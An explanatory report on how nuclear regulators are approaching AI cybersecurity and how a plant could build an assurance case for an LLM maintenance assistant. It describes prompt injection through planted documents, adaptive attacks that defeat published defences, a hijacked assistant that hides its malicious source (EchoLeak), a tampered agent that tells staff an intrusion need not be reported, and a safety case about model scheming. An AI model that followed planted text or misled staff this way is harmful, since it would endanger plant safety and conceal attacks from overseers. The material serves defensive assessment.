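Many of these gaps probably arise because the guides were written for plants run by people. For example, a guide written for operators who close valves by hand may not cover how to test software that decides when to close them. Start-up tests are also hard to rely on, because a model that passes in its first month can drift later or change when the vendor updates it.

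None of the eight categories specifically covers cybersecurity, although software for critical applications comes close. The "generally sufficient" finding is therefore weak evidence that the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 would stop someone from poisoning a model's data. The contractor also concluded that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps. It recommended guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and documenting computations and predictions. It also suggested a pilot programme to evaluate AI that the industry is likely to use.

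The working group considered nine ways to respond and preferred five, all forms of guidance, ranging from an internal handbook for NRC staff to a single regulatory guide covering all uses of AI. It ranked the other four as less desirable: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on outside AI standards, changing nothing, and writing new regulations. Dennis attributes the ranking to the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology in the nuclear sector.

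The advice against changing nothing is compatible with the 2024 finding, because a regulation can be broad enough to cover AI while the guidance beneath it leaves a plant unsure what to submit. Dennis notes that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete. The group recommended that each part of the NRC choose the format that suits its work. For example, a handbook might help inspectors but not a plant writing its cybersecurity plan.

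### What has followed

The NRC published an AI strategic plan five days after Dennis's presentation and held a public workshop in September 2026. *Super Intelligence* (2026), an NRC web page updated in November under the government's new name for AI, lists both among the agency's accomplishments. The list includes no guidance for plants on securing AI. A set of NRC slides on cyber inspections lists AI under "Preparing for the Future", with cloud computing and autonomous operations.

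Research on AI cybersecurity is at an early stage. *Research on Securing AI ML Used for SSEP Functions* (2026), a contract forecast posted in January, describes planned NRC research on protecting AI used for safety, security and emergency preparedness. In late May the NRC invited bids for a study, worth up to $250,000, of AI in existing and new reactors. Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026) reports that the contractor will list how plants use or plan to use AI, compare the cyber risks with Regulatory Guide 5.71, and draft a framework for assessing AI systems. Bidding closed on 2 June, according to SamSearch's *Cybersecurity of Novel Technology Implementations* (2026).

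The solicitation states that AI "will potentially require new cybersecurity regulatory guidance", which goes further than the 2024 review. OrangeSlices AI's *NRC Targets AI and Nuclear Cybersecurity in New Small Business Solicitation* lists the risks in the study that distinguish AI from ordinary software: model tampering, data poisoning, supply chain weaknesses, and problems with third-party training data and models. The list omits prompt injection, the attack most relevant to document assistants, though the study could still cover it.

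The $250,000 budget is enough for a survey but probably not for much testing. At an assumed $150 an hour, it pays for about 1,700 hours, less than one person's working year. A contractor could read documents and interview plant staff in that time, but would have little left for attacking real products to see which controls work.

### A lighter cybersecurity rulebook

The NRC is also trying to reduce the burden of its security rules while it studies AI. The June proposal carries out a 2025 executive order from President Trump. A draft of Regulatory Guide 5.71 would cut about 19% of the security controls, putting safety and security ahead of what the NRC calls "general cybersecurity hygiene". It would also give plants credit for good practices they already follow. The NRC (2026) lists the draft under 23 June, three weeks after bidding closed on the AI study, so the study's comparison with the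 guide can't have informed the draft. The NRC's explanation of the proposed cybersecurity changes doesn't mention AI.

Some of the cuts may be sensible, since engineers who spend less time documenting low-risk devices have more time for important ones. But basic precautions such as strong passwords can stop an AI-assisted attacker, as they did at Monterrey's water utility. The NRC could reduce the risk of cutting the wrong controls by completing the AI comparison before it finalizes the new guide.

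The proposal would also remove the separate requirement to report cyber events, under which no plant has ever filed a report. The NRC says plants have instead used its general reporting rules for safety and security events. Cyber events would then be reportable only under those rules. One of them is 10 CFR 50.72, which an agent sold by Nuclearn helps staff apply. An intruder who tampered with that agent could make it advise staff that the intrusion didn't need reporting. An attack that only corrupted an office assistant's answers might not trigger any of these rules, so the NRC might not learn of a weakness that many plants share.

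New reactors would get a choice of cybersecurity rules. The alternative, 10 CFR 73.110, is currently open only to plants licensed under Part 53, a new set of rules for many kinds of reactor. eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* shows that the alternative rule scales protection to the harm an attack could cause. The relevant harms are a release of radioactive material that exceeds off-site dose limits and the loss of digital functions needed for physical security. If a small reactor's design ruled out such a release, much of its AI could need little protection under this rule, perhaps even a model that adjusted the reactor's power.

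That would be reasonable if the analysis of consequences were right. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide to the alternative rule, includes analyses of the accidents and intrusions that a cyberattack could enable. This method could suit AI assistants better than a list of devices would. An analyst who starts from an accident can count a technician following an assistant's bad advice as a possible cause, even if the computer that gave the advice isn't connected to the reactor.

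The wider proposal has drawn criticism, though not over AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the aim is to save reactor owners money and that the changes would leave plants more exposed to terrorist attack. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save about $45 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

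### Whether AI needs rules of its own

A rule that requires a result rather than specific tests can stay useful as technology changes. The NRC took seven years to deny the industry's petition on the scope of 10 CFR 73.54, while resistance to prompt injection changed greatly from one 2026 model to the next. A regulation that prescribed tests for the earlier model could be obsolete before it took effect. A technology-neutral rule also avoids arguments over what counts as AI and keeps a vendor from escaping scrutiny by calling its product "advanced analytics".

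The case for separate rules is that a plant must be able to show that it has achieved the required result. The 2022 draft of Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes its controls as based on well-understood threats and "equally well-understood countermeasures". That isn't yet true of prompt injection, which no patch reliably removes, or of a trigger hidden in a model's weights. Without them, two plants could both claim high assurance for the same assistant, even if one had spent months on hostile testing and the other had only read the vendor's marketing material.

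The NRC's rule makes the plant's operator responsible for cybersecurity, even though the operator may have no access to a model's training data and little influence over its developer. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will put most duties for high-risk systems on the provider.

The working group's preference for guidance seems right for now, because the NRC doesn't yet know which tests a regulation should require. It could publish interim guidance within the existing rule and revise it as methods improve. But better tests won't help with an AI assistant that a plant has left off its list of critical digital assets. The NRC could address that without a new regulation by stating when an AI system that advises on safety equipment counts as a support system. It used interpretation in 2010 to extend the rule to turbines.

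### Shared principles and a mock case

Regulators elsewhere have also started with principles and exercises. In September 2024, the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The NRC describes it as guiding principles for using AI safely and securely while encouraging beneficial uses. Shared principles can help a vendor sell the same monitor in all three countries, but each regulator still decides separately whether to accept the vendor's evidence.

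British nuclear law largely sets goals, and a plant's operator has to show in a written safety case how it meets them. This approach can accommodate AI without a new rule for each technique. But it requires inspectors to recognise a weak argument about an AI model, which few people trained in reactor engineering have needed to do until now.

The NRC is working with French and German organisations on a more practical project, a framework for using and evaluating language processing in nuclear oversight. The American part concerns software that classifies and analyses written reports of events at plants, with experts still making the judgments. This raises a security concern because the regulated companies write many of the reports. A company that learned which wording the software rated as minor could describe its plant's problems that way.

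An exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency went further than the principles paper by having participants apply their ideas to a particular system, an AI application that detects anomalies in a plant's live data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) summarises the report on the exercise, published in April. Regulators, plant operators and technology specialists from several countries wrote a description of the application's use and a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, then examined both over two workshops.

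Covering these subjects in one case can expose conflicts between them. Some staff at a plant might want to send its data to an outside specialist who could spot a failing pump early, while security staff would want to keep the data on site. The two groups have to agree on a design to produce a combined case.

Participants saw potential for better safety margins, earlier detection of faults and lower costs. They were less sure how anyone would justify the system technically. They wanted independent checks on its data, records of where the data came from, and tight limits to keep the model within the conditions it was trained on. Dahm and colleagues' experiment on Purdue's reactor supports that last request, because their abnormality detector did much worse on false readings unlike those in its training data.

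The hardest use they discussed was relying on AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Suppose a component must stay below 350°C, and the plant normally holds it at 340°C because its instruments are imprecise. The owner installs a more precise AI model and raises the target to 346°C. If a fault or an attacker makes the model read six degrees too low, the component reaches 352°C. With the old target, the same error would have left it at 346°C, within the limit. An advisory model used this way becomes part of the safety argument and would very probably fall under 10 CFR 73.54.

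For decisions like this, participants wanted several different barriers. One suggestion was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. In the example, a physics calculation accurate to within four degrees would expose the six-degree error, as long as the attacker hadn't also falsified the readings it used. The report concludes that being able to explain an AI's output is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences. An explanation may show that a model relied on a particular sensor, but not whether the sensor's readings were accurate.

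Participants also warned that giving regulators live access to plant data could shift legal responsibility. If a regulator could see an alarm that the operator missed, people would ask after an accident why neither had acted. The report recommends forming a group to write technical guidance on AI's safe operating limits, explanations, uncertainty and validation. Participants discussed an imaginary system, so the exercise is better evidence of what regulators will ask than of how well any defence works.

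### The IAEA's part

In October 2025 the IAEA launched a research project on the computer security of AI. The work suits an international body because a small country with one reactor can't easily afford its own team to study attacks on AI models, and many countries are likely to buy from the same vendors. The agency also runs a network that supports operating plants and has a working group on AI. According to Dennis's slides, utilities, regulators, vendors and laboratories contribute to the network, which produces publications and webinars.

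The IAEA has much less authority over nuclear security than over safeguards, where a state's agreement with the agency gives inspectors legal rights. Each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, and the agency's security guidance isn't binding. IAEA inspectors can't order a plant to disconnect an AI system or to show them how it performs under attack. Any recommendations from the project will bind a plant only if its national regulator writes them into a rule or a licence.

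## What evidence a nuclear plant would need before using an AI assistant

Until a regulator sets tests for AI assistants, each nuclear plant has to decide how much evidence is enough. The industry already has a format for such decisions, called the assurance case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety version in 1965.

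A hypothetical LLM assistant searches a plant's records and drafts maintenance plans. It runs on the plant's own server, cannot change any record and has no connection to the controls. Planners copy what they want from a draft into the work-order system, and an engineer approves every plan before anyone carries it out.

### One claim and the six beneath it

An assurance case starts with a top claim, and if that claim is vague, the argument and evidence supporting it are hard to judge. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety case never defined "severe harm". The safety case also left unclear whether "the model" included tools and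 memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The plant's top claim should therefore name the version, the users, the harm, the attacker and the period:

> For the next 12 months, the plant's maintenance planners can use version 4.1 of the assistant to search records and draft plans without increasing the current risk of dangerous maintenance errors or leaks of protected records, even if an attacker has put documents in the assistant's library.

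Because the top claim includes the words "than they are now", the plant has to measure how often its planners make dangerous errors without the assistant, which it may never have done. Six narrower claims support the top claim. The stopping results in the table are illustrative, since no regulator has set any for such an assistant.

| Claim | Evidence | Who produces it | Result that stops deployment |
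|---|---|---|---|
| **Data access:** users receive only text they could open themselves | Searches from accounts with different permissions, aimed at marked decoy files | The plant's security staff | One passage from a forbidden file |
| **Hostile text:** planted text does not get a dangerous change past the reviewing engineer | Several weeks of attacks adapted to this assistant | Outside testers whom the plant hires | One dangerous change that an engineer approves |
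| **Correct advice:** approved plans are at least as sound as those written without the assistant | Thousands of realistic jobs, with the right answers agreed beforehand | Maintenance engineers with no stake in the purchase | One dangerous error in an approved plan, or more errors overall than the current method produces |
| **Containment:** even a hijacked assistant cannot send data out, alter records or reach controls | Inspection of accounts and network rules, and a trial with a hostile program in place of the model | The plant's network engineers, with an outside check | Any working route |
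| **Recovery:** staff can trace the damage and work without the assistant | Timed drills | Maintenance and operations staff | An affected plan that nobody finds, or urgent work that finishes late |
| **Supplier changes:** nothing changes until the plant approves it | Contract terms, version records and repeat tests | The vendor, with checks by the plant | The vendor can alter the system remotely or will not disclose a change |

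The vendor produces little of this evidence alone, because the plant remains responsible for the result. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), in which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes trial assessments of AI with nuclear companies, states that a plant may pass some oversight to suppliers but remains legally accountable. The plant also needs people who understand the product well enough to question the vendor's evidence, and ONR considers that skill limited in the nuclear sector.

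### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous error in a fraction *p* of jobs. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the plant can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

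That rate may not be low enough. A plant that drafts 10,000 plans a year could still have up to ten dangerous errors a year. Lowering that upper bound to one a year would take 30,000 tests without a dangerous error. If an engineer needs half an hour to mark each test, marking them all would take 15,000 hours, as much time as Diablo Canyon's staff spend searching records in a year.

Nuclear engineers have used such tests on simpler systems. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that engineers ran the computerised protection system at Britain's Sizewell B plant through 5,000 simulated emergencies, to support a claim that it would fail less than once in 1,000 emergencies. If such software fails a test, engineers correct it and restart the count from zero.

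The bound depends on several conditions, which a protection system meets more easily than an AI assistant. The tests must be independent, match the mix of situations in real use, and reveal every failure. A protection system resets after each shutdown, and since every simulated emergency should shut the reactor down, a failure is obvious. An AI assistant's failures can be harder to recognize, because two engineers may disagree about whether a maintenance plan is dangerous. And if someone writes 3,000 test questions by rewording 100 jobs, the questions may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which can only support a bound of 3%.

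A language model is also unlikely to draft 3,000 plans without a dangerous error. EPRI's prototype got one in five dismantling questions wrong. The plant should therefore test the plans that engineers have approved, since those are the ones technicians carry out. If 2% of drafts contain a dangerous error and engineers catch 95% of those, 0.1% of approved plans are dangerous. The plant can measure how many errors engineers catch by deliberately adding some to the drafts. But multiplying the two rates works only if the model and the engineer make mistakes independently, and a doctored manual can mislead both.

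Nuclear companies accept modest test targets where other barriers exist. One ONR trial concerned software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Its target was the industry standard of detecting 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. A test on 29 defects with no misses would meet that target.

### When an attacker chooses the input

The 3/*n* bound applies to the average over ordinary use, and an attacker doesn't use the assistant in the ordinary way. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example of how the bound changes when conditions change. Engineers run 3,000 tests on five types of event without a failure, but only six of the tests concern the rarest type. If real events occur in the same proportions, the bound is 0.1%. If the rarest type makes up 10.2% of real events instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4%.

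The arithmetic used for uncertainty about future conditions also applies to an attacker who can make the rare event happen every time. Six tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39%. If the attacker finds a type of input that nobody tested, the 3,000 tests put no bound on the failure rate for that type. An assistant that fails on one question in 100,000 has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, but an attacker needs to find only that question.

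Experiments with language models confirm that fixed tests make a defence look stronger than it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, while the best adaptive attack, which is revised in response to results, succeeded 41.8% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

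The outside testers, often called a red team, therefore need to know how the assistant works, see its answers, and have time to improve their attacks. They should add documents by the routes a contractor or vendor would use. Their most useful result is how much effort their first successful attack took. If they fail for four weeks, the plant learns only that this team could not succeed in that time, which is useful but is not a failure rate.

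### Why containment carries more of the argument

Limits on what the assistant's account can do hold no matter what text an attacker writes. For example, if the account has no permission to change a work order, no text can grant it. Engineers can inspect a complete list of permissions and network routes, but not every possible document.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary software that checked each answer for secrets before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The software could search for those secrets because the testers had planted them. A plant has no list of the secrets in two billion pages of maintenance history, so blocking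 every route by which data could leave would protect it better than filtering answers.

Ordinary software can still be set up wrongly. *AutoDojo* likewise cautions that defences that track where data came from resist any rewording of an attack only if someone has specified their rules correctly. The trial with a hostile program checks for such mistakes. Testers replace the model with a program they control and try everything the assistant's account allows. If they can't get data out or alter a record, a hijacked model can't either, at least until someone changes the network.

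*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, also recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. This is partly because testing is of limited use when a model is opaque and nobody has fully specified its correct behaviour.

Containment does not stop the assistant from giving bad advice, but the plant can design the system to reduce that risk. The model could find the relevant procedure and draft the explanation, while ordinary software copies every pressure, torque setting and part number from the approved procedure. An attacker could then no longer change those values by doctoring a vendor manual and would have to alter the approved procedure, which the plant should already guard more closely. The model could still leave out a step, so the software should also show the engineer which approved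 steps are missing from the draft.

### Methods that do without probabilities

Conventional risk analysis lists what could go wrong, estimates how often each event would happen (*f*) and how much harm it would do (*c*), and adds up the products:

*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

This works for pump failures, which have a long record, but it works badly for attacks on a new kind of software, because there is little data and an attacker who finds one route blocked will try another. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, propose using methods that don't need these estimates. They draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies, in five groups, from nuclear engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. The right-hand column applies one strategy from each group to the maintenance assistant.

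| Group | Possible use at the plant |
|---|---|
| Structural | Put several different barriers between the model and the outside network |
| Reactive | Suspend an account that suddenly asks about unrelated equipment |
| Formal | Go through the system part by part and work out what each failure would cause |
| Against adaptive opponents | Place decoy documents that no honest user would need |
| Long-term | Give the assistant to five planners before giving it to fifty |

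Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that security engineers already know many of these ideas, but consider others rare or new in AI, including bounding analysis. Here, that could mean assuming that an attacker fully controls the model and asking whether the plant could tolerate the result. The hostile-program trial is a practical version of that analysis.

Nobody has shown that the catalogue makes an LLM more secure. The earlier study that Gutfraind and Bier cite as evidence applied it to hallucinations in a working RAG system and did not cover attackers. Reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and found that the team had already considered or used another 31%. Those figures suggest that the catalogue is a good source of ideas, but they don't measure whether hallucinations became rarer.

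Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping safeguards add cost and can create new ways to fail, as happened at Three Mile Island. A plant could reasonably use the catalogue to look for gaps in its six claims, but it would have to test each safeguard it added.

### Write access, then access to equipment

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also written for ONR, grades AI systems by how much they do on their own. Systems that inform or advise rank as low risk, those with limited control as medium, and fully autonomous ones as high. Adelard adds that an advisory system could still be high risk if it misled operators about critical decisions. Adelard also considers how easily anyone would notice a failure. Errors in a plausible maintenance plan are hard to notice, so even the read-only assistant deserves more scrutiny than a "low" rating implies.

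If the assistant could write directly to work orders, a planner would no longer copy each draft across, and the plant would lose one chance to notice an error. The containment claim would have to change from "the assistant alters nothing" to a list of the changes it may make, such as creating a draft in a separate queue. Testers would then use the assistant's account to attempt any other action, including approving, closing or postponing an order, and every attempt would have to fail. The plant would stop deployment if even one order reached a technician without a named engineer's approval.

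Speed also becomes a concern, because a planner might copy 20 bad plans in a day, but a hijacked program could write 2,000 overnight and hide urgent plans among them. The plant would need to cap the number of drafts and run a drill in which staff undo a whole night's changes. It would also have to label text the assistant wrote, so that the assistant doesn't later retrieve its own mistakes as plant history. And it would have to reassess whether the system now supports a safety function and falls under 10 CFR 73.54.

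Before the assistant could have access to operational technology, engineers would need a different argument, showing on real hardware that the plant stays safe whatever command the assistant sends and whenever it sends it. The protection system could not share any sensor, network or software with the assistant. Statistical tests of the assistant would add little to this evidence. *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing* (Walker, 2024) describes such tests on a dual-relay arrangement at EDF Energy. They cost £50,000 to £70,000, took about two years, partly because of the pandemic, and showed that the arrangement would fail in fewer than one in 100 demands. A language model would be harder to test this way because it accepts any text, while a relay responds to only a few signals.

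ONR reports that research has not yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, though it sees signs that careful design of the surrounding system may be enough in some applications. A plant does not need to wait for better methods before using a maintenance assistant, because the assistant can work from readings sent out of the control network through a one-way link, and the plant can block any connection back into that network.

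### Approving an update

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the version the plant tested, so strictly speaking, a new model resets the count of clean tests to zero. ONR, however, does not expect complete revalidation after every change, and wants plants to assess first what a change could affect. A new manual in the library may need only a check on its source, while new model weights could alter any answer.

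Marking 3,000 plans again at half an hour each would take 1,500 hours, and few plants could do that several times a year. The plant could instead give the old and new versions the same jobs and mark only the plans in which a value, part or step differs. If 10% differ, the marking takes 150 hours. The plant should keep the questions secret from the vendor and replace some each time, because a model that has trained on the answers will pass without being safer. The outside testers would also repeat their best attacks and try new ones, since one recent Claude model was worse than its predecessor at blocking prompt injections.

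A slow approval leaves the plant running the older, often weaker model. Containment makes the wait more tolerable because it does not depend on which model is running. When the plant switches, it should keep the old version ready in case the new one causes problems.

An assistant's behaviour can also change without an update, for instance when planners start asking about newly installed equipment. ONR warns that such unintentional changes can invalidate earlier evidence, so the top claim expires after 12 months even if the vendor has changed nothing.

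### Tracing errors and working without the assistant

The plant must keep a log so that, if a page in the library turns out to be false, it can find every plan that relied on it. The log must record the user, the question, each passage the software retrieved, the version of the model, the answer, and the engineer's corrections. Citations in the answers aren't enough, because in EchoLeak the hijacked assistant left the malicious email out of its references. The retrieval software should write the log to a place the assistant's account cannot alter. The questions can also reveal sensitive information, so the log needs as much protection as the records themselves.

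A drill can test both the log and the staff. An instructor declares one page false and gives the team a day to list the affected plans. Then, without warning, the instructor switches the assistant off for a week.

ONR wants safety cases to consider how reliance on AI affects skills over the long term, particularly where a person must step in if the AI is unavailable. Suppose a plant has 72 hours to repair a safety pump before it must shut down the reactor, and the repair takes 50. Before the plant had the assistant, planning such a job took 12 hours, which left ten to spare. If planners who have relied on the assistant for two years now need 25 hours without it, they miss the deadline by three. A plant that tested planning without the assistant only once, before deployment, would have recorded the 12 hours and missed the later decline.

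### When an assurance case becomes paperwork

Critics object that developers write safety cases to support a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a term from the safety profession, and say the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises the same concern. He argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

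The bias may be unintentional. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that developers who want to show that a model is safe may choose tests that are less likely to bring out its dangerous abilities. A maintenance manager who has championed an assistant could similarly pick routine jobs for the trial. Such choices are harder to spot in a long assurance case. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), assurance cases can fill several hundred pages, and people still review them mostly by hand. The paper proposes using language models to help with the review, under human supervision. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, fears that automation could make matters worse by producing fluent documents that nobody involved really understands.

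There are still few published examples, and some are exercises. Adelard wrote sample cases for a British regulatory trial in 2023, and the OECD exercise that Nuclear News described produced a mock one. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers a real product, and Barrett and colleagues praise it as unusually open about its reasoning and possible flaws. But they could not tell whether it influenced the decision to deploy the model. They judged its tests moderate evidence that the model did badly on those tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

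They also found a counterexample to one of its main premises, that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. It needed no stealth because ordinary controls failed to stop it and it arrived through a trusted route, similar to the one a plant's AI vendor has.

Feakins and colleagues respond to the objection about paper safety by arguing that it comes from writing the safety case too late. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. A plant that started its case before choosing a product could still decide that the assistant should never read security files, or never write numbers, but one that started after installation could do little more than describe the product.

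Barrett and colleagues use independent reviewers who try to show that the system is unsafe. Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months and wrote three "counter-cases" against the main parts of DeepMind's argument. This adds up to about four months of one person's work, which a nuclear plant could pay for, especially if several plants share an assistant. Bloomfield also wants each person involved in the decision to write down what they understand about the system and its risks, so that others can challenge it. At the plant, the manager who signs the approval should be able to explain what would happen if someone tampered with a pump manual. Bloomfield describes the method as work in progress, and it has not yet been shown to work.

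These replies show how to write a better case, but they don't show that a bad result would change the decision. The DeepMind reviewers had little contact with the company, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been in use for months when they published. A plant has an advantage over an AI developer because it can reject the product and keep searching its records as it does now. Before testing begins, it should agree which results would stop the project and give someone outside the project the power to enforce this. It should also wait until testing is finished to sign the contract, since a manager who has paid for three years and announced a launch date will find it much harder to act on a single leaked passage.
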